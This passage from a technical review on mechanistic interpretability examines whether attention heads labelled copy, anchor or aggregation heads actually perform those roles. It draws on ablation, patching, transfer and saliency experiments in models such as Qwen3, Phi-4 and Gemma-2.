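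Nguyen and colleagues argue that removing the heads damages reasoning but leaves the written format intact. That holds for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, which followed the format in at least 94% of their answers on both benchmarks with all three groups removed. The two Qwen3 models followed it in only 1–44% of their answers, so removing the heads disrupted more than their choice of rules and premises.

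On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, removing one group of heads lowered scores about as much as removing random heads, but removing all three groups lowered them substantially more than removing the same share at random. The effect was smaller than on the logic problems and varied between models. The heads are therefore especially important for logical reasoning, but they also contribute to other tasks.

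### Are these the heads that AAI selects?

The later study does not compare its heads with copy, anchor or aggregation heads, so the overlap is unknown. In Qwen3-8B, 3% of the heads is about 35. AAI's diagonal rule typically selects 7–20% of a model's heads, so two to seven of those 35 would qualify by chance. The comparison would take little work, because both studies used Qwen3-8B and Phi-4.

In one example, Phi-4 with all three groups of heads removed had to decide whether a character called Rex is large. It cited "Each numpus is fruity" to conclude that Rex is a numpus, and later invented a "pmpus" that the problem never mentions. But it still copied most of its conclusions into the knowledge base, the running list of established facts. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that updating the knowledge base doesn't depend on the removed heads.

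The AAI paper attributes copying into the knowledge base to copy heads. If heads other than those that choose rules do this copying, the two groups are probably at least partly different. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single published output, and even there the model left "dull" and "not fruity" off the list.

### Necessary heads whose role does not transfer

Even a head that passes a removal test may not do what its label suggests. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, put such labels through four tests:

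1. **Necessity:** does removing the head harm one kind of task more than others?
2. **Decodability:** can a simple classifier tell from the head's activity what the task is?
3. **Repair:** after removal, does restoring the head's original activity in the same prompt undo the damage?
4. **Transfer:** does moving the activity into a different prompt make the model perform the original prompt's operation there?

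Quirke tried them on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using five kinds of short question: arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. The clock questions asked for the time some hours before or after a given time.

On these questions, removing five selected heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which reduced its probability to about 15% of its original value. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. Restoring the most important of the five heads while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing that head. These results are consistent with the head adding or subtracting hours, but they don't establish that it does.

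Quirke then took the head's activity from a question that required addition and put it into one that required subtraction. This raised the log-probability of the first question's answer by 1.209. When both questions required the same operation, the corresponding rise was larger, at 1.338. The head was carrying general information from the first prompt, and there was no sign that it carried addition in particular.

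In other cases the output barely changed. For example, one Mistral-7B head repaired essentially all the damage on date questions, but moving its activity to another prompt changed the log-probability by only 0.001. None of the heads that Quirke put through the full set of tests clearly passed the last test.

These results make sense because each test measures something different. A model may depend on a head because the head maintains context that many later operations use. A classifier may find information in the head's activity that the model never uses. Restoring a head's own output in the same prompt would repair the damage regardless of what that output contained.

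The negative results are limited because Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The test may also miss an operation that a head does carry. In a control experiment, a known task signal raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task unclear, but the same signal had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite.

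### Writing a choice and making it

The patching experiments on logic problems go further than repair in one respect, because they move a head's output between two different prompts. In the example with Rule3 and Rule2, if a head's clean output carried only "use the rule about L", later layers would turn the patched output into "2", because that rule is Rule2 in the corrupted prompt. A head that instead pushes the model toward "3" must already carry something tied to the rule's number or position.

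Such a head writes the choice, but it could be either searching the rules itself or passing on the result of an earlier search. Patching its whole output cannot distinguish between the two.

*A Implies B* tests what a head does by patching its queries, keys and values separately. Its hypothesis is that some heads in Gemma-2-9B find the rule that the question asks about. To test this, the paper swaps the order of the two rules in the prompt, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, and patches only the keys at the rules' positions from the swapped prompt into the original run. A head that searches for the right rule should now attend to the wrong place. The suspected heads had the largest effect on the answer.

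They sorted the important heads into four families, which find the rule, move information about it, process the facts, and select the answer. When only 13 heads responded normally to the question and all others were frozen in their corrupted state, the model kept 94% of its usual preference for the right answer. Leaving out any one family reduced this to 17% or less, and for three of the four families the model then preferred the wrong answer.

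This is much better evidence for a role than an attention map alone, although the maps were consistent with it. On average, the rule-finding head gave over 85% of its attention to the conclusion of the correct rule. The problems had only two rules, and the detailed results are about the first word of the answer, so these heads may not have the same roles in a long ProofWriter solution.

### Two patterns, one of which mattered

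The closest causal test of an aggregation label comes from *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models connect words with what they describe. Wu, Ma and colleagues trained small models on transcripts of adults talking with children, which included descriptions of the scene. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for descriptions and one for speech, so a model had to learn that the two tokens for "book", for example, go together.

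They looked for the gather and aggregate heads that Bick and colleagues had described, in which one head collects information at a token and another retrieves it. They counted a head as an aggregate head if at least 30% of its saliency ran from the described object to the token just before the spoken word. Saliency multiplies each attention weight by how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the model's error, so unlike an attention map, it includes some information about effects.

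The researchers then switched off each group and compared it with an equal number of random heads from the same layers. They measured surprisal, which is higher when the model finds the correct word less likely. These are the results after 20,000 training steps, when the intact model's surprisal was 4.77:

| Heads removed | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate heads, about 7 on average | 5.62 | 4.76 |
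| Gather heads, about 6 on average | 4.69 | 4.79 |

Removing aggregate heads did clear damage, and the matched controls rule out the number of heads and their layers as explanations. A version with photographs gave a similar result later in training. These results make it more credible that some heads specialise in retrieving information from one important token.

But the gather heads met an equally strict criterion, and removing them did no harm. Wu and colleagues suggest that their short prompts left little information to gather. Whatever the reason, a clear pattern accompanied an important function in only one of the two groups. AAI's criterion is looser than both of theirs, because it uses only the attention map and accepts a column under any token.

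### A name for a function and a rule for selecting heads

Calling a head a "copy", "anchor" or "aggregation" head is a claim about what it does. AAI also relies on a second claim, that heads with a certain pattern are good ones to reweight, and either claim could be true without the other.

AAI changes where a head attends, so the head's original role may matter little. The effect depends on whether later layers can use what the head extracts from its new target, which the attention map does not show. A head could therefore be badly mislabelled and still respond well to reweighting.

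If a head does copy premises into the knowledge base, moving its attention elsewhere might interfere with that copying. The heads behind the three decisions also may not be the best ones to steer, since removing a head is a different intervention from redirecting it.

The two claims also need different experiments. Comparing AAI with reweighting random heads would test the selection rule but not the names. To test the name "copy", researchers could change "Gary is round" to "Gary is rough" where the model first derives it, then patch the supposed copy heads at the point where the model repeats the premise in its knowledge base. If those heads do the copying, patching them should make the model write "rough" there, and patching random heads from the same layers should not.

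Anchor heads would need a different test, because the residual stream preserves a token's information without them. Researchers could replace these heads' output with its average over many prompts and check whether the model still uses the premises correctly. If it reasoned just as well, "anchor" would be the wrong name for what these heads do, even though the diagonal would still describe where they attend.
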